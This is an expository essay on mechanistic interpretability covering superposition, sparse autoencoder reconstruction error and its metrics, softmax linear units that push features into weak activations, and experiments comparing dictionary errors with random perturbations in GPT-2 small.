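# Measuring the computation that monosemantic units leave unexplained

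## What counts as unexplained, and how it is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. The network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. In a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each token has its own list of activations at every layer, often a few thousand numbers long. Researchers try to work out what these activations represent and how later layers use them.

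The single number, or neuron, is the obvious unit to start from, but it mostly works poorly. A neuron with one meaning is monosemantic, and a neuron with several unrelated meanings is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or under 2%.

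### Features in superposition

A feature is a property that the network itself represents or uses, for instance that the text is in Arabic script. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which is to say a fixed pattern spread over many neurons. Bricken and colleagues accordingly write an activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, the matching f is that feature's strength on the current token, and b is a constant offset.

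A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was present only rarely, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions.

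Rarity matters because features that share dimensions interfere with one another. If five features lie along directions spread evenly over a plane, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 31% of a neighbour's value (the cosine of 72 degrees). If neighbours are seldom present together, the network can remove this interference by subtracting a fixed amount from every reading and setting anything below zero to zero, though this also weakens the true signal. The cut-off at zero is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, shows this in the smallest case, two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a cut-off recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

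Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network's features are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with its neurons, each neuron mixes several features even though no two features overlap. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence about how many features a layer holds.

### Two ways to impose one meaning per unit

Researchers have tried to get units with one meaning each either by constraining the network during training or by fitting a new set of units to its activations afterwards.

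Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalizing the hidden layer's total activity during training, and the networks then did worse at their task. The researchers expected a large loss of performance in language models too, because so many features of language are rare and superposition packs rare features tightly. Bricken and colleagues tried several ways of inducing sparse activity in training, including the extreme case in which only one neuron is active at a time. That case rules out superposition, but they still found neurons with several meanings.

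Their explanation rests on a small calculation with one neuron, which either fires or stays silent, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

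Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. The toy case supports only the narrower claim that the usual training objective discourages one meaning per neuron when there are fewer neurons than contexts to tell apart. They also note that other objectives need not have this problem, and the squared error they later use to fit units does not.

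Fitting units after a network is trained does not harm its performance, but it leaves uncertain whether the units match anything the network uses and how much of its activity they miss.

### Sparse autoencoders and the remainder

The usual tool for fitting units to a finished network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, normally many more than the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

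z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

SAE(x) = Dz + b

The encoder, made up of the matrix E and the offsets b and c, turns x into a long list z with one entry per dictionary direction. The function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder matrix D holds the directions as its columns, scales each by its entry in z and adds them up. Each entry of z is a latent, a candidate for a feature that may or may not match one. Training minimises

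‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets the rate at which the one trades against the other. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The common versions differ in σ and S:

- ReLU: σ keeps positive values and zeroes the rest, and S is the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty).
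- TopK: σ keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, with no penalty, because k fixes L0 directly.
- JumpReLU: σ keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and S counts the active latents.

The choice affects how much is left unexplained. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that an L1 penalty depends on how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it activates, so a ReLU autoencoder underestimates even the features it has found. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that latents can also "die", meaning they stop activating altogether during training. Up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents.

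The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild is the remainder:

e = x − SAE(x)

Researchers also call the remainder SAE error, or dark matter. Since the activation x equals SAE(x) plus the remainder e exactly, adding e back restores the original network, but e has no description of its own. Some of it comes from poor fitting, such as shrunken or dead latents, and some may come from structure that a short list of directions cannot express, such as a component spread thinly over many directions. Its size therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on the network. A small remainder does not guarantee a good explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, and would explain nothing.

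The remainder matters for safety because it limits what an auditor can claim. Elhage and colleagues argue that a complete list of a network's features would permit statements such as "no feature for deception takes part in this computation". If an audit reads only named latents and finds none for deception, it cannot support such a statement, because the feature may still lie in e. Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, has argued that dictionaries may miss a great many rare features.

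### Scoring a reconstruction

The simplest score compares the remainder with the activations themselves. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

average of ‖x − SAE(x)‖² ÷ average of ‖x − mean of x‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always returns the mean activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" for the variance in activations that the autoencoder leaves unexplained.

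Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights a direction by how much it varies, whether or not later layers use it. Shi and colleagues cite a case where the direction with the most variance at one site had no functional effect after the first position of the text. An autoencoder trained on reconstruction alone used 593 latents for that direction, while one whose training took the network's output into account used two.

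Splicing tests use more directly. The researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer, replaces x with SAE(x), lets the remaining layers run, and examines the predictions. The loss usually rises, but a bare rise is hard to judge, so researchers compare it with the harm from ablation, which means deleting the activation by setting it to zero or to some neutral value. The resulting score is loss recovered:

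(ablated loss − spliced loss) ÷ (ablated loss − normal loss)

The share of loss that a dictionary recovers depends on the choice of ablation. Suppose that a model's normal loss is 2.0 and that splicing raises it to 2.4. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 10, the dictionary recovers (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2.0), or 95%. If replacing the activation with its average over many texts gives a loss of 6, the same dictionary recovers (6 − 2.4) ÷ (6 − 2.0), or 90%. Splicing adds 0.4 to the loss in both cases, but the unrecovered share doubles from 5% to 10%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 autoencoders, uses zero ablation. Shi and colleagues cite other work that argues for using the mean, and warn against comparing the two kinds of score.

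Zero ablation overstates a dictionary's quality most in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, because zeroing the stream erases everything the earlier layers have done. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4's residual stream, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. They prefer to measure the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. By that measure, the spliced GPT-4 matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

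Bricken and colleagues report lower percentages of loss recovered, 79% for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% for one of 131,072, but these may be no less impressive. They worked on the neuron layer of a one-layer model, where the baseline is milder because zeroing removes only that layer's contribution. They also caution that even a fair percentage can mislead, because they expect a long tail of features, with each further point of loss taking more latents to recover than the last.

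Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, whereas the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two predictions in full. For each position, it adds up P(t) ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t)) over every possible next token t, where P is the normal network's prediction and Q is the spliced network's. Suppose the normal network gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced network gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is identical, but the KL divergence is about 0.42. KL is also never negative, so an improvement at one position cannot cancel a worse prediction at another, as it can in the average loss. Some researchers also rescale KL against ablation. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses one minus the spliced network's divergence divided by the zero-ablated network's, which brings back the baseline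 problem. All of these scores measure the total damage from dropping the remainder, but they don't show which parts of the network's behaviour depended on it.

### Several quantities called dark matter

Shi and colleagues collect published figures for the unexplained part of a network and find that they measure three different quantities. The table restates each figure as the share left unexplained.

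| What researchers counted | Out of what total | Network | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | All variance in a middle layer's residual stream | Claude 3 Sonnet | 35% or less |
| Activation variance, extrapolated to ever wider dictionaries | All variance at layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% |
| Paths from input to output | All such paths, weighted by strength | An 18-layer model with a dictionary of 10 million latents | 39% |
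| Prompts | The prompts that the researchers tried | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters |

The 18.6% is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, beyond the widths anyone measured. The 39% is the share of weighted influence that passes through at least one error node in circuit diagrams. These diagrams trace influence through latents, and the error nodes mark where the unexplained remainder enters. The last row reflects the researchers' own judgement that their diagrams gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, a figure they call hard to pin down.

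Variance can't be converted into influence at a fixed rate, because the effect of each unit of variance differs from one direction to the next. The inert direction with 593 latents is one extreme. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment near the other extreme, on the vectors that a model forms for particular concepts. One component held a median of 6 to 7% of such a vector's variance. Swapping it for the same component of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else in the vector did so in 5%. The exact rates are tentative because the experiment used a company's private models and has no known replication.

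The path figure also depends on how long the paths are. A longer path has more chances to meet an error node, so the figure can fall because paths got shorter, even if the dictionary accounts for each step about as well as before. The share of prompts depends on which prompts the researchers picked and what they accepted as an explanation. One missing step can leave a prompt unexplained even when the latents carry nearly all the variance on it.

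## Softmax linear units, an activation function that hid some features

Before sparse autoencoders became the standard tool, researchers had already seen a gap between what they could read in a network and what the network used. In *Softmax Linear Units*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to make neurons readable by design. They changed one small function inside a language model before training it. People could then make sense of many more of the model's neurons than usual, and the model performed about as well as an ordinary one. The researchers also found signs that the model still used other features, which had become harder to find.

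### A function that favours single neurons

The models were transformers, the design behind most language models. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's activations at a time. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two multiplications is the activation of one neuron. Many transformers used the activation function GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). It acts on each neuron separately, leaving large positive values almost unchanged and pushing large negative ones to nearly zero.

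Elhage and colleagues replaced GeLU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The share of entry i is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over the whole list, so the largest entries get nearly all of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's activation by its share, so strongly active neurons suppress the rest. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

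SoLU shrinks a feature spread over several neurons much more than an equally strong feature on one neuron. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of the length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps 25%. Spread evenly over 100 neurons, the same feature would keep 1%. The researchers hoped that training would therefore move features onto individual neurons.

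### Performance before and after normalisation

Models that used SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the larger ones lost the most performance. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, which also occurred in the toy networks.

The researchers recovered the performance by adding layer normalisation straight after the SoLU, hoping to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. Layer normalisation subtracts a list's mean from every entry and divides by the list's standard deviation, usually followed by a trained scale and offset. They trained models with between 10 million and 50 billion parameters, and every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. On seven standard tests, the SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, and neither kind of model was consistently better. The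 team had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate SoLU's performance.

Models with equal scores can still differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes a 2023 experiment that used a trained linear map to connect the early layers of one small SoLU or GeLU model to the later layers of another. At every layer tried, the loss rose more when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than the other way round. Standard tests did not easily reveal this difference. It may arise because SoLU layers pass on less of what a GeLU model's later layers need, or pass it on in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

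### The blinded ratings

Elhage and colleagues tested whether neurons were easier to interpret in SoLU models than in ordinary ones, using models of each kind with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in all, and three authors rated them without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, the rater had one or two minutes to look at about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly, with the activations highlighted. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

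In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. The raters judged 60 neurons from each model, so the gap was about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. The researchers did not know why the gain shrank. Larger models may have neurons with subtler meanings that raters miss in a two-minute look, or SoLU may work less well at that size.

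Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the ordinary activation function. This model scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU itself may account for only about half of the gain at that size.

The raters judged each neuron by its strongest firings, which is a more important weakness than the sample size. They also read the activations after SoLU had shrunk the weak ones but before the added normalisation. A neuron with one clear meaning at high activation and many unrelated meanings at low activation would therefore pass. A neuron that fired on only some phrases about music would also pass, since the raters saw few examples where it did not fire.

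In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially in models designed to make strong activations clean, as SoLU models are.

### How small activations get through

Layer normalisation removes the overall scale of a list of activations. Three neurons with activations (0.03, 0.02, 0.01) have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.0082, so normalisation gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). The activations (3, 2, 1) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, and they give the same result. Anyone inspecting the neurons before normalisation would dismiss the first list as noise, even though later layers receive the same signal from both.

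A faint pattern passes through normalisation at full strength only if no neuron in the list is firing strongly. Adding a fourth neuron with an activation of 3 to the faint list gives (3, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01), which normalises to about (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.59). The gaps between neighbouring faint entries shrink from 1.22 to less than 0.01. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU therefore creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only on tokens where no neuron-aligned feature is active.

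There is also a short algebraic argument. The softmax divides every entry by the same positive number, the sum of the exponentials, and layer normalisation cancels any positive factor that the whole list shares. It follows that

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

where LN is layer normalisation. The division by the sum, which did much of the work of shrinking spread-out features, therefore has no effect on what the model finally does. It changes only the numbers that a researcher reads between the two steps. The exponential still favours large entries over small ones in the same list, which may be why some features move onto neurons anyway.

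### The evidence for hidden features

The first clue to superposition was that adding normalisation, which lets spread-out features back in, restored the performance that models lost with SoLU alone. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and they are right not to claim more, because normalisation may also have helped by making training easier, which was their original reason for adding it.

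The researchers then looked at neurons directly. For a variety of neurons, they collected text at activation levels from weak to strong, before and after the normalisation. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, the examples taken after normalisation included many more that did not fit the neuron's supposed meaning, especially at weak activations. One author checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that meaning, and at low activation levels the unrelated ones were much more common after normalisation. He did the sorting informally and knew which examples came from before normalisation and which from after. The researchers considered the effect too striking to be due to bias, but only one person judged the examples, and only for one neuron.

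The experiment suggests where the hidden features might be, but the paper doesn't estimate how many there were or how much of the model's performance depended on them. A natural test would be to delete the weak activations and measure how much the loss rises, but the paper reports no such test. SoLU models also have no dictionary, so there is no reconstruction to subtract and no remainder of the kind autoencoders leave.

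Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, later proposed ways to look for this smearing in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems for newcomers to the field. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried three of them on a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon, in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They looked for neurons with weak activations whose removal raised the loss sharply, and found no distinct group. This is a weak test, because a feature spread over hundreds of neurons may barely depend on any one of them. They also picked out tokens where the MLP mattered to the prediction although no neuron stood out, and found that normalisation did not amplify the activations there more than elsewhere.

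This second result is some evidence against the idea that SoLU hides features, at least in a very small model. But the team warns that it worked quickly without checking its results carefully, and it considers the question unresolved. The algebra shows that a SoLU model can pass features through weak activations, and the "left" and "right" neuron suggests that at least one model does, though nobody in this exchange measured how much.

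### Was the trade worth making?

Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who read only the SoLU activations could easily miss the hidden features and believe they understood everything. They still consider SoLU an improvement. Before it, they had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of any model, despite a lot of work. In SoLU models they found early neurons that respond to a word in one language, such as "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, and a middle-layer neuron that fires on numbers only when they count people. In a one-layer model they could also check a neuron's meaning against its effect on the output. For example, a neuron that fired on base64, a way of encoding data as text, raised the probability of the mixed-case fragments found in such text.

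How good this tradeoff is depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A clean German neuron helps someone studying how the model handles German, even if other features are hidden. An auditor trying to rule something out may be worse off than with an ordinary model, because the readable neurons can make the auditor overconfident while other features remain hidden.

The blog post *Interpretability isn't free* reproduces a comment in which the writer Gwern asked whether methods like this end up rewarding networks that look simple but hide their real computation. He compared this to CycleGAN, an image-translation network whose training encourages it to hide data inside pictures. The SoLU result supports only part of his concern. Nothing in the training objective rewarded the models for looking readable to a person, and the weak activations could be read directly after the normalisation.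 But designers chose the architecture partly for how readable its neurons looked, and that kind of selection could favour hidden computation even if training does not.

*Interpretability isn't free* makes a more general objection. If superposition is useful, a network of fixed size and design should perform worse when it is made readable. If it performs just as well, that suggests the extra features are still hidden somewhere in it. Adding neurons would not help for long, because there is always some finer distinction worth learning. The author calls the argument informal and is not confident in it. But it fits SoLU well, since performance recovered only with the step that can carry hidden features.

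### What replaced it

Anthropic kept trying to train monosemantic models for some time, and Bricken and colleagues say the team would have accepted poor performance for the sake of research. The team gave up after the experiments with one active neuron at a time. Most of the effort moved to dictionaries fitted after training, and Nanda noted on his list of problems that sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which of them mattered.

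Later work has imposed stricter constraints during training. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina argue in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) that SoLU only shrinks weak activations, which can conceal a neuron's other meanings without removing them. Their models keep the K largest activations in each MLP and set the rest to zero, with no normalisation between the neurons and the MLP's output. In the main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can fire on a token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The new examples still favoured strong firings, so the score, like the 2022 ratings, gives less information about weak ones. The models are also tiny, with five layers trained on children's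 stories.

Ordinary neurons may be more promising than the SoLU project assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons in an ordinary model were enough to control its behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Neurons are therefore a workable unit for tracing a particular task, although a neuron that matters to one task can still have several unrelated meanings elsewhere.

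*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the smuggling of features through normalisation as SoLU's main limitation and as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one function. One such approach forces most of a transformer's weights to zero, and another sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Expert routing may move the problem again, this time to the choice of expert, which *RouterInterp* (2026) argues can have several unrelated meanings even if each expert's own features are clean.

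## Dictionary errors compared with random errors of the same size

Unlike a SoLU model, a sparse autoencoder leaves a remainder on every token. The remainder's effect on the model's predictions depends on its direction as well as its length, because later layers use some directions more than others. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced a model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the true activation, and compared how much each replacement changed the model's predictions.

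### The test and its result

Let ε be the length of the remainder on some token. All the points at distance ε from the activation x form a sphere around it, and SAE(x) is one of them. Gurnee drew another point x′ from the sphere, with every direction equally likely:

‖x′ − x‖ = ‖SAE(x) − x‖ = ε

If the remainder behaved like random noise, replacing x with either point would do about the same damage.

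Gurnee used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. Joseph Bloom had trained the autoencoders on the model's residual stream, each with 32 latents per dimension, or about 24,600 latents. Gurnee ran the model on 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128, and replaced the activations at every position in one layer at a time.

The reconstruction disrupted the model's predictions more than a random point at the same distance from the original activation, and this held at every layer. The KL divergence from the normal predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and the loss rose about 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens did not drive the averages. Gurnee called the errors pathological because autoencoder training treats all errors of the same length as equally bad, yet these errors were consistently more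 harmful than random ones. He worried that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make dictionaries more faithful to the model.

The gap was smaller for autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers, where the KL ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee expected this, because replacing one layer's output changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream.

### Shrinkage and compounding errors

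Gurnee tested whether the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty could explain the gap. Scaling each activation down to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, gave a KL divergence of almost zero. Stretching each reconstruction to the length of the original activation raised the KL slightly, because it moved the reconstruction further from that activation. The damage in the residual stream therefore comes from the direction of the reconstruction. For the attention autoencoders, the change in length explained more of the gap.

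Dictionary errors on neighbouring tokens might also point in similar directions and add up, whereas random errors are independent and tend to cancel. Gurnee tested this by replacing the activation only at position 32, in 16,000 contexts, and following the effect over the next 16 tokens. Every kind of replacement did less damage than before. But the reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the random point's at positions 32 and 33, except at position 33 for layer 11. Correlated errors may add to the damage, but they don't explain the gap.

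For some tokens at layer 6, he compared the KL of the reconstruction with the KL of each of 500 random points. Many reconstructions had about the same KL as a typical random point, and many others had a far higher one. The ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 is therefore an average over both groups. Tokens with a large gap between reconstruction and random KL at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

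### Missing features or slightly wrong ones

Gurnee did not know why the gap arose, but he listed several possible causes. The sparsity penalty may lead a dictionary to drop features that are active very often or that usually occur together. GPT-2 small's information about a token's position in the text takes up about 20 dimensions, so a dictionary would need about 20 active latents to rebuild it accurately, in addition to any latents for the content. A mention of Central Park might also need latents for New York City, New York State and the United States. Dropping some of these features completely could harm the predictions more than representing all of them with a little noise. Gurnee also suggested that some features may be nonlinear, that the autoencoders may have needed more training, or that GPT-2 may be unusual.

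One commenter on the post thought that the result might be tentative evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders. Suppose later layers read an activation by measuring its length along particular directions, and treat readings below a threshold as zero. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.036 with any given direction, so a random error of length ε typically moves each reading by less than 4% of ε, and later layers could filter out much of this. An error made of real feature directions would mostly change a few readings, and could push them past the threshold. So a dictionary with the right directions and slightly wrong strengths would do more damage than random noise of the same size.

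The commenter also suggested checking this by changing the strengths of the active latents, without changing how many are active, and comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same length. If the latents are real features, the first change should do more damage. Gurnee thought the basic argument made sense, but replied that it seemed to predict unusually high damage from every reconstruction, while many of those he had examined did about average damage.

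Another commenter questioned whether a dictionary should have to preserve every probability, since some differences between predictions may just be noise. Gurnee answered that KL gives little weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. The loss results also support his answer, since loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token and still shows a similar gap between dictionary errors and random errors.

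### Why isotropic noise is a weak baseline

Gurnee's random errors were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. He listed this as a possible problem, and one commenter thought it was the whole explanation. Gurnee gave the example of a space of 1,000 dimensions in which most activations lie within 500 of them and the model mostly ignores the rest. A random error spreads its squared length evenly over all 1,000 dimensions, so about half of it falls in the dimensions the model mostly ignores. The dictionary has learned to rebuild activations that lie within the other 500, so its errors will mostly lie there too.

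For small errors, KL grows roughly with the square of the part of the error that the model responds to. Even if the dictionary's error were ordinary within the 500 dimensions, it would therefore have about twice the KL of the random one. By the same rough arithmetic, GPT-2 small would have to respond to only about 350 of its 768 dimensions for this to explain the ratio of 2.2, and about 170 to explain the ratio of 4.5.

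The variance of real activations can be much more concentrated than this. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 99.9% of the variance in some models' activations lies along a single direction.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, showed that the choice of random direction matters, though they did not test dictionary errors. They moved activations in GPT-2 small in various directions and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed. Isotropic random directions had much less effect than random directions drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations (the covariance describes how much activations vary in each direction).

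They also found that rotating real activations in a random direction barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat region a plateau. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) describes a similar pattern on the path from one input's activations to another's, with little change for most of the way and then a sudden shift. The ratio in Gurnee's test can therefore depend on ε, since a short error may stay on the plateau in every direction while a longer one leaves it in only some directions.

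### A baseline built from real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that moving towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving towards a random one with matching covariance, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of features. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this comparison was flawed because moving from x towards another activation y adds a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. Removing part of x caused much of the change in the predictions.

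Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two other activations, neither of them the one under test. If each activation is a constant offset b plus a sum of features, the offset cancels:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ (f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂))d₁ + (f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂))d₂ + …

The result is a blend of the directions that the model normally uses, and the researcher can scale it to any length. It is still somewhat artificial, because some features enter with negative strength, which probably has no meaning in the model. Lee and Heimersheim made one version from pairs of real activations and another from pairs of random vectors with matching covariance. The two versions had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions, and both changed them much more than isotropic noise did.

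They then reran Gurnee's test on his autoencoders and several others. They confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than isotropic errors of the same length, but the excess mostly disappeared against either of the new baselines. At layer 6, the reconstruction and the covariance-matched baseline had nearly the same KL for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. A longer forum version of the paper gives the results by layer, where the reconstruction sometimes did more damage than this baseline and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the errors are no longer pathologically large, though they could not explain the variation between layers.

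I find their main conclusion convincing for GPT-2 small, partly because they chose a strict baseline.

The directions they rejected, which subtract part of x, did more damage at the same length, so using them as the baseline would have made the dictionaries look better. However, their result is an average over 2 million tokens, and they warn that a mean may oversimplify. The average could match the baseline even if, as Gurnee found, some reconstructions are ordinary and others very harmful.

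Using a covariance-matched baseline instead of isotropic noise makes dictionary errors look less unusually harmful, but it also weakens some evidence in favour of dictionaries. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that moving an activation along a latent's direction changes the output more than moving it in an isotropic random direction. Lee and Heimersheim found this too, but when they compared latents with the covariance-matched baseline, some had more effect and others less, depending on the type of autoencoder and its L0.

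Matching the covariance also affects the comparison. If 99.9% of a model's activation variance lay along one direction, a covariance-matched random error would usually point almost entirely along that direction. Whether the dictionary looked good or bad would then depend mostly on how sensitive the model was to changes along it.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, a 2026 study of attempts to suppress personal information in a model's output, warns that isotropic noise might disrupt predictions more than a push along a chosen latent does. The noise is nearly at right angles to the directions that activations occupy, so the extra disruption would have nothing to do with personal information. The study therefore includes a control that pushes equally hard along the directions of 20 other live latents from the same dictionary.

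### What a ratio can and cannot show

The equal-distance test measures whether the remainder points in directions that the model is sensitive to. A ratio well above 1 against isotropic noise shows that it does, and the change of baseline did not alter this result. Lee and Heimersheim changed how much damage counts as normal for an error of that length, but splicing in the reconstruction still altered GPT-2's predictions by the same amount. An error as harmful as a blend of real activations is still a concern when estimating how much computation the dictionary has missed.

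A low ratio can also be misleading. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end autoencoders, which learn to preserve the model's output, not just its activations. Their remainders are long but do little damage to the output. When the researchers lengthened the remainder at layer 6, the KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply (two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average). They suspect that some of these autoencoders put their errors in parts of the space that real activations rarely occupy. Such a dictionary would score very well on this test even if it had not found the model's features.

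The ratio also does not reflect the length of the error. Each dictionary is compared with random errors as large as its own, so a poor dictionary with a large ε could have the same ratio as a good dictionary with a small ε. Gurnee recommended reporting the KL of the reconstruction and of the random point side by side, which avoids this problem.

One missing feature, small mistakes in the strengths of many latents, or a distortion introduced by the autoencoder itself could all produce the same KL, so none of these numbers shows what the remainder contains. Engels and colleagues, who cite Gurnee's result, study the remainder itself by separating the part that a linear map can predict from the part it cannot.

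*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a related experiment that moved an activation towards either a second real activation or that second activation's reconstruction. The model responded almost identically in both cases, though the sudden change in its output came slightly later on the way to the reconstruction. So GPT-2 processes reconstructions much like real activations, with some loss of information. The experiment is less sensitive than Gurnee's, however, because the remainder is only a small part of the large move from one activation to another.

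### Beyond GPT-2 small

Gurnee asked others to repeat the test on other models. Logan Riggs made a partial attempt on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, another small language model. He used the outputs of the attention and MLP layers and matched the angle of the error instead of its length. At GPT-2's first attention layer, random errors did much more damage than the autoencoder, with a KL of about 2.6 in one case compared with 0.46. He suggested that dictionaries may do better than random errors when both are far from the original activation, and worse when both are close to it.

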